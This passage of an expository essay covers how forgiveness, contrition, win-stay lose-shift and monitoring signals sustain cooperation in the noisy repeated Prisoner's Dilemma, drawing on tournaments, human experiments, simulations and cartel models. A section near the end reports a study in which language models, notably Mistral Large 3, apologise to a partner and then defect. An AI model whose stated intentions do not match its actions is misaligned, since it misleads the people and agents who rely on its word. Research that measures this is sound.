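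The rerun of the second tournament with 1% noise conflicts with the finding of Bendor and colleagues. Its winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, compared with 65% for the field as a whole and 70% for tit-for-tat, which finished outside the top ten. Knight and colleagues also found that strategies did better if they cooperated less than the players they met. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the mix of strategies in Axelrod's tournament. Entrants wrote them for a game without errors, and some, such as Tester, were designed to find players who would forgive too much, so a strategy facing them had to limit its forgiveness.

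### What people do

The results of computer tournaments depend on which strategies enter, so psychologists and economists have also tested forgiveness on people. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) had participants exchange coins with a partner that was really a program. In each of 53 rounds, both sides had ten coins and chose how many to give away. A coin was worth half a guilder to its holder and a full guilder to the other side. One version of the program returned as many coins as it had last received, and a more generous version returned one more.

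In the noisy conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in eight of the rounds, and only the giver knew. The table shows the average number of coins that the 184 people in the analysis meant to give.

| Whose gifts lost coins | Strict partner | Partner who added a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 7.63 | 6.77 |
| Both sides' | 5.15 | 6.81 |
| The participant's | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| The partner's | 4.60 | 6.30 |

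Noise sharply reduced giving when the partner was strict and returned exactly what it received, but made no significant difference when the partner was generous and returned one coin more. The extra coin gradually repairs a loss. If two generous players are giving ten coins each and noise reduces one gift to eight, the reply is nine and the next is ten. Two strict players would keep passing the eight back and forth. Participants also judged the strict partner less kind and more selfish when there was noise, though it followed the same rule throughout.

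Averaged over all conditions, the generous program earned 7.97 guilders a round and the strict one 7.86, a difference that was not significant. The two sides' combined earnings rose from 15.58 with the strict program to 16.77 with the generous one, so nearly all of the gain went to the participants. A designer who cares about joint earnings would choose the generous program, but a purely selfish player would have little reason to.

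The experiment favoured generosity in some respects, since all the noise was harmful. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which mixed harmful and helpful errors, the extra coin raised joint earnings but did not raise cooperation above the strict partner's level. Van Lange and colleagues also expected generosity to fail among people who mainly want to beat the other side, or when errors are so frequent that a kind gesture no longer stands out. They cite simulations in which a rule that returns slightly less than it received did best once noise occurred every other round.

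In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with one another for money, choosing their own strategies. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments each move flipped with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own moves had flipped but not when their partners' had. Cooperating gave the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the player, depending on the treatment.

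The study separates two habits that are usually both called "forgiveness". Lenient players don't retaliate for a first defection, while forgiving players, in the study's sense, retaliate but then return to cooperation. Errors encouraged both. The figures below come from the treatments in which cooperation was worth four times its cost.

| | No errors | Errors in 1/16 of moves | Errors in 1/8 of moves |
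|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after retaliating | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

At the lower error rate, people were so patient that they cooperated as much as they did without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to chance. Players mostly decided whether to forgive by counting their partner's recent defections. The researchers estimated that 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats at the higher error rate, and that 42% at the lower one waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. When they added random forgiveness to the possible strategies, longer memory still explained most of the leniency.

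Leniency earned more only where cooperation was valuable enough. Given how the other participants played, tit-for-two-tats would have earned an average of 29.67 units a game in the treatment where the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, compared with 29.01 for tit-for-tat and 21.04 for constant defection. The order reversed when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, with constant defection earning 3.73, tit-for-tat 2.40 and tit-for-two-tats 1.53. This is because the limit on q falls as the benefit falls. After adjusting for the study's error rate and game length, the limit is 0.62 for the fourfold benefit and 0.24 for the twofold one, and at 1.5 even complete strictness can't deter defection.

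Tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium strategy in any treatment, because a player who alternated between cooperating and defecting would have earned more against it than another tit-for-two-tats player would. Yet hardly anyone alternated. In the fourfold treatment, the best reply to the full mix of players was to defect once at the start and then play tit-for-two-tats, but this would have earned only 0.2% more than simply being lenient. Perhaps people had too little to gain from exploiting lenient players, or played too few games to learn how. An opponent with more practice might well learn. A 2016 replication project by Camerer and colleagues reproduced the study's result, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

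### What generosity does to a population

Biologists raise a different objection, about what happens when successful strategies spread. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of players who respond to the other's last move. Defectors took over at first, then a few strict reciprocators displaced them, and finally generous players displaced the strict ones. With 1% errors, a small group of strict players can grow among defectors, but a small generous group can't. Once strict players are common, a generous newcomer earns an average of 2.92 against them, while they average only 2.25 against each other.

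In a population of generous players with q = 1/3, a player who always cooperates earns 2.9702 a round and a generous player earns 2.9703. Selection can hardly act on such a small difference, so unconditional cooperators may multiply by chance. A constant defector earns 4.94 a round against each of them, and once they make up about 24% of the population, a defector earns more than a generous player does. Defectors then spread and the cooperators disappear. The population is back where it started, and strict players must reduce the number of defectors before generous players can spread again.

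Strictness doesn't cure this weakness. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns 2.96 and a tit-for-tat player 2.25, so selection favours the cooperator. Fudenberg and colleagues also found, with their payoffs, that unconditional cooperation could invade tit-for-tat in every treatment except the one with the lowest benefit. The lack of anything to punish drives the cycle. If a few defectors are always present, they hold unconditional cooperators back, because a generous player earns 0.69 against a defector and an unconditional cooperator only 0.04.

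Later models suggest that forgiving strategies can last. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous zero-determinant strategies, which forgive defectors, and found that they still resist invasion in evolving populations. When any strategy for the game could evolve, selection disproportionately favoured generous ones.

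*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reached a similar result for the game in which players take turns. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again even if the other player has defected a second time. This ends the run of mutual defection that a single mistake causes between two tit-for-tat players in that game. Unconditional cooperators rarely appeared in the simulations, which suggests that forgiveness does not always let them invade. Forgiver failed when the benefit of cooperation was too small or when exploiters already dominated the population.

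How much forgiveness works best also depends on how harsh the environment is. In a student project, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers (2020) simulated agents on a grid who played their neighbours and died if they ran out of energy. Some rules forgave 10% of defections and others 60%, the rate that had done best in earlier work on play between neighbours. With noise, harsher conditions favoured the more generous rules. But when there were many errors or potential defectors, players who accepted punishment for their own mistakes did better than those who forgave everyone at a fixed rate.

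### Longer memory

A player that remembers more than one round can adjust its forgiveness to the opponent. Suppose it cooperates until it has seen five defections in the last hundred rounds. With a 1% error rate, an honest partner reaches five in only about one in 290 blocks of a hundred rounds. A constant defector reaches five in five rounds, and a player that defects every other round does so in nine. A patient cheat can still exploit this rule. Since errors account for only about one defection per hundred rounds, the cheat can add three deliberate ones and stay below five. The cheat gains six extra points from those three defections, and the forgiver loses nine.

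With 10% errors, the threshold would have to be 19 defections to keep false accusations of honest partners about as rare. Honest partners defect by mistake ten times on average, so a cheat could add eight deliberate defections, and the forgiver would lose 24 points. Memory reduces the loss from forgiving, but the loss still depends on the amount of noise.

Otto Borufsen's entry in Axelrod's second tournament already combined a way to break out of alternating defections with a check on the opponent's record. It made this check every 25 rounds and switched to defection if the opponent seemed random or mostly hostile. It came 16th in the noiseless contest that Knight and colleagues ran among 272 strategies, the best result of the original entries. Omega tit-for-tat, which came third, also counts signs of an echo, cooperates to end it, and gives up on opponents that look random. Several of the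 older programs ranked higher with noise, when their extra rules had errors to handle. The best of them came 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5%.

Most of the other leaders were strategies trained by computer. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained theirs against more than 170 opponents. These strategies won standard tournaments against the same opponents and, along with one human-designed strategy, led the noisy tournaments. The trained strategies cooperate strongly with each other and exploit weaker opponents, so they succeed partly because some players forgive too easily, and partly because they trained against much the same opponents they later met. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* examined 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed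 well in every kind of setting. The best performers were generous but quick to retaliate, and they adjusted how much they cooperated to suit the other strategies in the tournament.

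## Repairing a mistake: contrition, win-stay lose-shift and apology

Generous tit-for-tat forgives mistaken and deliberate defections at the same rate, and the injured player bears the loss from both. But a player that defects by mistake often knows it and could help restore cooperation. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule for doing so, which game theorists now call contrite tit-for-tat. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistaken defection without retaliating.

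### Who owes whom

A contrite player has to tell deserved punishment from a new attack. Sugden solved this by giving each player a "standing", good or bad, that records whether it owes the other something. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) set out the rules in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing before and the other player was not, in which case the defection counts as justified punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat defects only when the defection is justified in this way.

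Suppose again that Alice and Bob cooperate for 19 rounds, and then Alice defects by mistake.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Standing afterwards | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | C | C | Both good | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | D (slip) | C | Alice bad, Bob good | 5 | 0 |
| 21 | C | D | Both good | 0 | 5 |
| 22 | C | C | Both good | 3 | 3 |

Bob retaliates in round 21, just as he would under tit-for-tat. But Alice doesn't copy his defection in round 22, because she was in bad standing when he made it. Under tit-for-tat, she would have copied it, starting an echo. Here, each player loses one point from the slip, earning 5 over two rounds instead of 6.

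Two contrite players average 2.98 a round with 1% errors, slightly more than two generous players with q = 1/3. A constant defector stays in bad standing and earns 1.07 against a contrite player, the same as it earns against tit-for-tat.

Both players also have good reason to go through with the repair. Bob earns 5 by retaliating in round 21, compared with 3 if he cooperates, and he loses nothing later because Alice accepts the punishment. Alice earns 0 and could earn 1 by defecting again, but she would then stay in bad standing and face the same punishment a round later. Accepting it at once is better for her if δ is above 1/3. Deliberately defecting from mutual cooperation leaves a player worse off if δ is above 2/3. Above that value, neither player can gain by departing from the rule at any point, including just after a mistake, whereas under tit-for-tat a player sometimes can.

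Sugden showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can invade a population that uses it, as long as players make occasional mistakes. The proof depends on these mistakes because without them, a population of contrite players would never see a defection, so a variant that responded differently to defections would do just as well and could spread by chance. With mistakes, every situation comes up now and then, and the variant scores lower because of its different response. Mistakes can also make bad outcomes stable. Robert Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) showed that constant defection is stable in this sense, as is a modified tit-for-tat.

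To see which stable strategies would emerge, Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with constant defectors and received random new strategies over time. Moves went wrong with probability 0.001. With a temptation payoff of 5.5, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant, and the other 21 ended with another cooperative rule based on standing. With a payoff of 3.5, contrite rules took over in 71 runs, and 9 runs ended with strategies that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Every error in these simulations was an execution error, the kind that contrition handles well.

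Standing also takes more memory than it seems to, because no fixed number of remembered moves can replace the single extra label it adds for each player. If two players have been taking turns defecting for longer than their logs go back, the logs don't show who started.

### Two records that disagree

Contrition fails if the players disagree about who is in the wrong. Suppose both cooperate in round 20, but Bob misreads Alice's move as a defection.

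| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's record | Bob's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | C | C (but sees D) | Both good | Alice bad |
| 21 | C | D | Bob bad | Both good |
| 22 | D | C | Both good | Alice bad |
| 23 | C | D | Bob bad | Both good |

Bob defects in round 21 to punish an offence that never happened. Alice sees his defection as unprovoked, so she punishes him in round 22. By then Bob considers the matter settled, so he mistakes her punishment for a second offence. Each player applies the rule correctly and believes that all their own defections were justified, so neither ever has a reason to be contrite. They average 2.5 points a round until another error interrupts the cycle, as two tit-for-tat players would.

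An execution error does the same damage if the player who makes it doesn't notice. In Au and Nau's tournament, for example, contrite tit-for-tat would treat the other player's retaliation as an unprovoked defection.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, avoids the question of blame. It repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. As four numbers it is 1, 0, 0, 1, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, reported its unexpected success in simulations of evolving populations. Here is how two such players recover from Alice's slip:

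| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | D (slip) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 21 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

Alice did well in round 20, so she repeats her defection. Bob did badly, so he switches to defection. Both do badly in round 21, so both switch back to cooperation.

A perception error leads to the same sequence one round later. If Bob misreads Alice's cooperation in round 20, he alone defects in round 21, both defect in round 22, and both cooperate in round 23. The players don't need to agree on who was at fault, because a one-sided defection by either player leads to mutual defection and then back to cooperation. With 1% errors, two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.95 per round.

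The trouble is visible in Alice's payoffs. Over rounds 20 and 21 she earned 5 + 1, exactly what she would have earned from cooperating twice. She could have defected on purpose and lost nothing, while Bob lost 5 points. For the strategy to be evolutionarily stable, the two rounds must be worth less than steady cooperation:

T + δP < R + δR.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires δ to exceed 1, which is impossible. In an infinitely long game, the two sides are equal.

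A constant defector exploits the same weakness every second round. Against it, a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates and earns 0, switches to defection and earns 1, then switches back. The defector alternately earns 5 and 1, an average of (T + P)/2 = 3, which equals the payoff for mutual cooperation. A small error rate breaks this tie in the defector's favour. With 1% errors, the defector earns 2.985 a round against win-stay, lose-shift, while two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn 2.951 against each other. Defectors also earn more against other defectors than win-stay, lose-shift players do, so they outscore win-stay, lose-shift in any mixture of the two.

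The table compares the strategies at a 1% error rate. The last row shows a more cautious version of win-stay, lose-shift that cooperates again only after two rounds in which the players' moves match.

| Strategy | Each of two copies earns | A constant defector earns against it | It earns against that defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.36 | 0.69 |
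| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.99 | 0.54 |
| Two-round version | 2.91 | 2.32 | 0.70 |

Small changes to the rule or the payoffs can remove the weakness. A player that cooperates only 90% of the time after mutual defection limits a constant defector to 2.88 and still earns 2.94 with a copy of itself. The original rule also works when the temptation payoff is lower. *The Pavlov Strategy*, an essay that praises the rule, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a constant defector averages only 1.5, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation. In that setting, tit-for-tat players had to considerably outnumber win-stay, lose-shift players to beat them.

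Many models use simpler payoffs, where a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, only three of the 16 memory-one strategies without random choices cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare. Of these three, only win-stay, lose-shift can be a Nash equilibrium, and it is one if b is at least twice c.

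Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another error makes it stop. At a 1% error rate, it earns about 4 points a round against them, and they earn about 1.5. This keeps unconditional cooperators from multiplying as they can among generous players.

People may use a smarter version of win-stay, lose-shift. *The Pavlov Strategy* describes a 1996 experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which 70% of participants played similarly to this rule. They kept defecting against partners who didn't object, as the rule does, but unlike the rule, they eventually recognised constant defectors and stopped cooperating with them.

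Another advantage of win-stay lose-shift, according to *Pavlov Generalizes*, is that an agent using it needs to know only whether its own payoff was good. An agent using tit-for-tat has to identify the other agent and decide which of that agent's actions count as cooperation, which may be hard in games with more than two moves. The essay describes a learning rule in which contented agents repeat their actions and discontented ones act at random. The agents eventually settle on the actions with the highest total payoff, but only after a very long search. If they instead try to work out what payoff they can reasonably expect, a bully can convince them to be content with very little.

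### Which repair works with which partner

In most of these results, a strategy plays a copy of itself. Two strategies that each correct errors when playing their own copies may fail to do so when playing each other. If a contrite player defects by mistake against a win-stay, lose-shift player, the contrite player then cooperates to make amends, but the other switches to defection, earns 5 points and keeps defecting. From then on they repeat a three-round cycle in which one defects alone, then both defect, then the other defects alone, and each averages 2 points a round. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated the long-run result for rare errors, which with the payoffs used here is 2.33 points a round for each player, barely more than two tit-for-tat players earn.

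A contrite player does better with a tit-for-tat partner, but it repairs only its own slips. If the partner slips, the contrite player punishes it, the partner copies the punishment, and the contrite player treats this as a new offence. With 1% errors, the contrite player averages 2.54 against tit-for-tat. A generous player averages 2.92 because it can end the retaliation no matter who slipped first.

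This difference probably explains the main result of Wu and Axelrod, who compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov in theory, in tournaments, and in simulations where successful strategies became more common. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. A contrite player gets the full benefit of its rule only if its partners also make amends for their own mistakes.

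For the tournament, Wu and Axelrod added noise to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, whose entrants had mostly written their programs for a game without errors. Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well, as Axelrod (2000) recalls in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, but Pavlov and a generous variant of it did not. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust. This is to be expected with the tournament's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, since any program that gave up and defected for good would have earned about 3 a round against Pavlov.

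A designer who knows that all the agents will run the same code and that both sides will see any slip should therefore prefer contrition, but some generosity is safer among strangers.

### Correcting errors without being exploited

With one round of memory, a player has to choose between repairing mistakes and protecting itself. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* classifies the 16 strategies by whether they are "rivals", meaning that they never end up with less than their opponents. None of the three strategies that cooperate fully with themselves is a rival. The four rivals, which include tit-for-tat and constant defection, do not recover reliably from errors. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this choice by remembering standing as well as the last round. Other researchers have looked for strategies that avoid it by remembering more moves.

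One approach is to punish for longer. The two-round version of win-stay, lose-shift in the table responds to a slip with two rounds of mutual defection and then cooperates. A deliberate defector earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 from cooperating, so the two no longer tie. The strategy is stable if δ is above about 0.62. Boerlijst and colleagues described a rule that behaves this way, Prudent Pavlov, and showed that it also recovers from perception errors. It does so by labelling its own defections and ignoring the other player's standing, so the players make no judgements of each other that could conflict.

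Christian Hilbe and colleagues extended the idea to any length of memory in their 2017 paper, *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*. They looked for strategies that cooperate with their own kind, correct errors and retaliate, and arrived at a family called "all-or-none". A player who remembers k rounds cooperates only if, in each of those rounds, either everyone cooperated or everyone defected. Win-stay, lose-shift is the member with k = 1. With a larger k, defection is less profitable but repairs take longer, and a constant defector can still exploit the strategy in one of every k + 1 rounds.

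Another approach is for a player to remember its own mistake. Yi and colleagues combined tit-for-tat with its opposite, anti-tit-for-tat, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. A player normally uses tit-for-tat and switches to anti-tit-for-tat after making a mistake. If Alice defects by mistake, her moves from that round on are D, D, C, C, while Bob's are C, D, D, C. Both cooperate again after three rounds, in which each earns 6 points instead of 9. The players need no public record of standing, but they must see each other's moves correctly. *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) found similar strategies by simulation. On a grid of 250,000 players with two rounds of memory, two of the surviving strategies played ordinary tit-for-tat until an error occurred, then used the extra memory to return to cooperation. No opponent could exploit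 either strategy repeatedly.

Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek called strategies of this kind "friendly rivals". A friendly rival is efficient, meaning that two copies cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare, and defensible, meaning that no opponent can earn more than it does in the long run. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, they used a supercomputer to check all 2^64 strategies that remember three rounds and make no random choices. About 7 trillion qualified, or one in 2.6 million. About 4.3 trillion of these can also exploit unconditional cooperators, which keeps those cooperators from spreading.

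The most common recovery pattern among those 4.3 trillion strategies is the one in the first table of this section. One player defects by mistake, the other defects once while the first cooperates, and both return to cooperation. About 21% of the strategies do this, so remembering three rounds of moves can replace keeping track of standing after a simple error. All of them also defect against a player that has defected three times in a row while they cooperated, because otherwise that player could exploit them forever.

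Longer memory doesn't help with this kind of repair if a player remembers only what the other did. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which strategies of this type can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, even against opponents with longer memories. These strategies can be forgiving but not contrite, because a player that ignores its own moves can't tell deserved punishment from an unprovoked attack.

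### Saying what happened

All the repairs so far use moves in the game, so players lose points making them. A message could reduce that loss. If Alice defects by mistake, she might tell Bob that she meant to cooperate, and Bob could choose not to retaliate. But a deliberate defector can send the same message.

Antonio Arechar, Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand tested this in *"I'm just a soul whose intentions are good"* (2017). Participants played repeated games in which the move played sometimes differed from the one they had chosen, and they could tell their partners which move they had intended. Most people were honest, although lying carried no penalty. The messages increased cooperation when the payoffs made it very rewarding, but reduced it when it was less rewarding. The researchers concluded that such messages help only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate.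 The result is less favourable than that of the earlier experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, where players did not have to trust anyone's word.

Compensation can make an apology more believable. Suppose Alice defects by mistake, earning 5 points to Bob's 0, and then gives him 2.5. If they both cooperate in the next round, each has earned 5.5 over the two rounds. Under contrite tit-for-tat each would have earned 5, because Bob would have defected in the second round while Alice cooperated. Compensation also keeps deliberate defection unprofitable, since 5.5 is still less than the 6 from steady cooperation. It works only if Alice transfers the points and Bob accepts them as settlement.

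### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied whether language models cooperate after apologising. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each paired with a copy of itself. The prompt told both copies how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's answers, both chose a move for the next round, and the trial ended. The researchers collected 8,640 records of these trials, using three sets of payoffs. In 480 of them, an apologising model could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other's penalty points.

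GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely did so otherwise. Mistral and Claude were less discriminating. Without information about earlier rounds, Mistral apologised every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 of those trials, both copies apologised and then defected. Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only with the harshest payoffs.

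Whether Claude apologised also depended on earlier apologies. In trials that included a previous round, it apologised for a one-sided defection about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised before, but only 23% of the time if it alone had apologised.

The next table covers trials in which the apologising model had defected against a cooperator. The two middle columns come from trials in which no compensation was offered, and the last two from trials in which it was.

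| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Apologies with compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that it would cooperate. Claude's apologies were a weaker sign but still informative, since Claude cooperated only 41% of the time after such a defection if it had not apologised. Mistral's apologies after mutual defection were a bad sign, since it cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't.

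Compensation was no more reliable. It preceded mutual cooperation every time for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but Claude reached mutual cooperation more often after apologising without paying (9 of 16 trials) than after paying. The models chose whether to apologise and pay, so these comparisons can't establish the effect of either. The compensation also had no effect on any later payoff, because the trial ended one move later.

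Some of the broken promises look like confusion about the game. The prompts labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both sides cooperate by choosing Option A. A model that then chose Option A defected, even though it did what it had proposed.

Looking only at the next move may also make some repairs seem worse than they were. In 22 trials Gemini apologised for a one-sided defection without paying. It then cooperated in all 22, while its partner defected in 18. Those defections could mean that the partner rejected the apology, but two contrite tit-for-tat players would also make these moves in the round after a slip, then return to cooperation one round later. Ufeoshi and colleagues' trials stopped too early to tell whether the models would have done so.

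The models also had not made a mistake. The prompt told each model that it had chosen to defect, and did not suggest that the defection was accidental or that the partner might have seen a different move. The study therefore measures how models respond to a described offence. It does not test whether they could notice an accidental defection during a game, explain it truthfully and persuade the other player to believe them.

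## When each side sees something different

If Bob misreads one of Alice's moves, two tit-for-tat players fall into the same echo as after a slip. So do two contrite players, because their records of who is at fault no longer agree. Both cases assume fixed strategies, and another problem appears if players can reconsider during the game. Bob may realise that the defection he saw was probably a misreading and that punishing it would only start a round of retaliation. But if he would let it pass, and Alice knows this, she can defect without being punished.

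Whether this happens depends on what the other player saw. Under public observation, all players receive the same signal, right or wrong, as when the members of a cartel all read the same market price. Under private observation, each player receives its own signal and can't see anyone else's. In the cartels George Stigler described in 1964, for example, each firm knows only its own sales, so it can't tell whether a bad month came from weak demand or a rival's secret discounts.

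### Punishing when nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains how a cartel can sustain itself using a public but unreliable signal, the market price. Its members agree to restrict output, which keeps the price up. No firm can see how much the others produce, and the price also moves with demand, which no firm observes directly. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without a cartel, keep it there for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict it again.

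In this equilibrium, no firm ever exceeds its share. Every firm can work out that cheating would be unprofitable for the others, so when the price drops, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still start a price war, because each firm expects the others to raise output and its best response is to do the same. If the firms agreed to overlook low prices that they knew came from weak demand, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would collapse.

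Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model. In an example using roughly Porter's estimates for that industry, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so a war starts about once a year. In this model, the cartel could not last without these price wars, which economists had usually taken as evidence that a cartel was breaking down.

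The same scheme works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob can see only whether a joint project succeeds in each round. It succeeds with probability p = 0.9 if both cooperate and q = 0.5 if one of them defects. After a failure, both defect for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. At δ = 0.9, it takes at least five rounds of punishment to deter a deliberate defection. With five rounds, Alice and Bob earn an average of 2.46 points a round, with later rounds weighted by δ. They earn less than the 3 points of constant cooperation only because they punish failures that neither of them caused.

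### Why a shared signal can still be costly

A better-designed punishment would reduce this loss, but only slightly. Let L be the number of points that each player expects to lose after a failure. Defecting gains a player T − R = 2 points and raises the chance of failure by p − q, so deterrence requires (p − q)L to be at least 2. But the project also fails with probability 1 − p when both players cooperate, which costs each of them (1 − p)L a round. With the smallest L that deters defection, each earns

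3 − 2(1 − p)/(p − q),

which is 2.5 in this example. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, derives the same formula for slightly different payoffs. It gives the most that players can earn from any scheme in which both always make the same move.

The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so greater patience does not help. Suppose that after each failure, a public lottery decides whether the players switch to mutual defection for good. At δ = 0.9 they need to switch after 37% of failures, and at δ = 0.99 after only 3%. But patient players lose much more from permanent defection, so the average is 2.5 in both cases. The players could earn more with a more accurate signal, for example 2.96 if p were 0.99.

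Some loss is unavoidable here because a failed project is equally strong evidence against Alice and Bob. If the players could tell who had defected, they could take points from the defector and give them to the other player, and no points would be lost. Because they see only that the project failed, they have to punish both. A rule that transferred points from Alice to Bob after every failure would give Bob a reason to cause failures.

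In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed that this loss disappears if a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of public signals as a deviation by another. Their result is a "folk theorem", a proof that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets more than it could secure on its own.

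An example with payments shows why the condition matters. Suppose a public record lists each player's move separately, and each entry is wrong 10% of the time. A player whose entry shows a defection pays the other 2.5 points. Cooperators pay in 10% of rounds and are paid in 10% of rounds, so they average 3 points. A defector gains 2 points but loses 2 on average by paying in 90% of rounds instead of 10%. A payment slightly above 2.5 therefore deters defection. If refusing to pay ends cooperation for good, players will pay as long as δ is above about 0.56.

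If players can't transfer points, the suspect can instead cooperate in later rounds while the other player defects, much as a contrite player does. This wastes some points, because the pair earns 5 + 0 in each such round instead of the 3 + 3 from mutual cooperation. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem implies that the waste shrinks towards zero as players become more patient.

### How private signals undo cooperation

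Now suppose that Alice and Bob each see only their own signal of the other's move. A short argument appears to show that they can't cooperate at all. It rests on four premises:

1. Both players are certain to cooperate in round 1, and both know this.
2. Their errors are independent, so whether Bob misreads Alice has no connection with whether Alice misreads Bob.
3. A player who has learned nothing about the other's past or future moves acts as it would have acted anyway.
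4. The players can't tell each other what they saw.

Suppose Bob sees a defection in round 1. He knows from the first premise that Alice cooperated, so he must have misread her move. By the second premise, his mistake tells him nothing about what Alice saw or what she will do next. He is in the same position as if he had seen her cooperate, so by the third premise he makes the same move in round 2 in either case. Alice reasons in the same way. But if neither player's later moves depend on the first signal, a defection in round 1 has no consequences, and both should defect, which contradicts the first premise. If both are instead certain to defect in round 1, the same argument applies from round 2.

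The third premise often follows from self-interest, without an extra assumption about psychology. Suppose both players use permanent punishment, with δ = 0.9 and 1% misreadings. After a bad signal in round 1, Bob believes with 99% confidence that Alice is still willing to cooperate. He can expect about 14 points from the rest of the game if he carries out his threat, and about 27 if he continues as though he had seen cooperation. Alice can foresee this, and if Bob would ignore every such signal, she could earn 5 points a round by defecting.

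Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Topics in Repeated Games* that it covers any game in which a single round has exactly one Nash equilibrium and players do not randomise in that equilibrium. If errors are independent and every signal is always possible, the only equilibrium of the repeated game that satisfies the first and third premises is one where players repeat the one-round equilibrium forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they always defect.

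The argument holds however rare misreadings are, as long as they sometimes happen. Even if Bob misreads a move only once in a million rounds, he still attributes an apparent defection in round 1 to a misreading, because in equilibrium the probability that Alice defects in that round is zero.

Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody has cheated, but they still punish because each firm knows that the others saw the same low price and will raise output in response. Bob has no such assurance about Alice, who probably saw nothing wrong. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, a survey by Kandori (2001), likewise attributes the difficulty of private signals to the lack of common information.

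### Starting with some doubt

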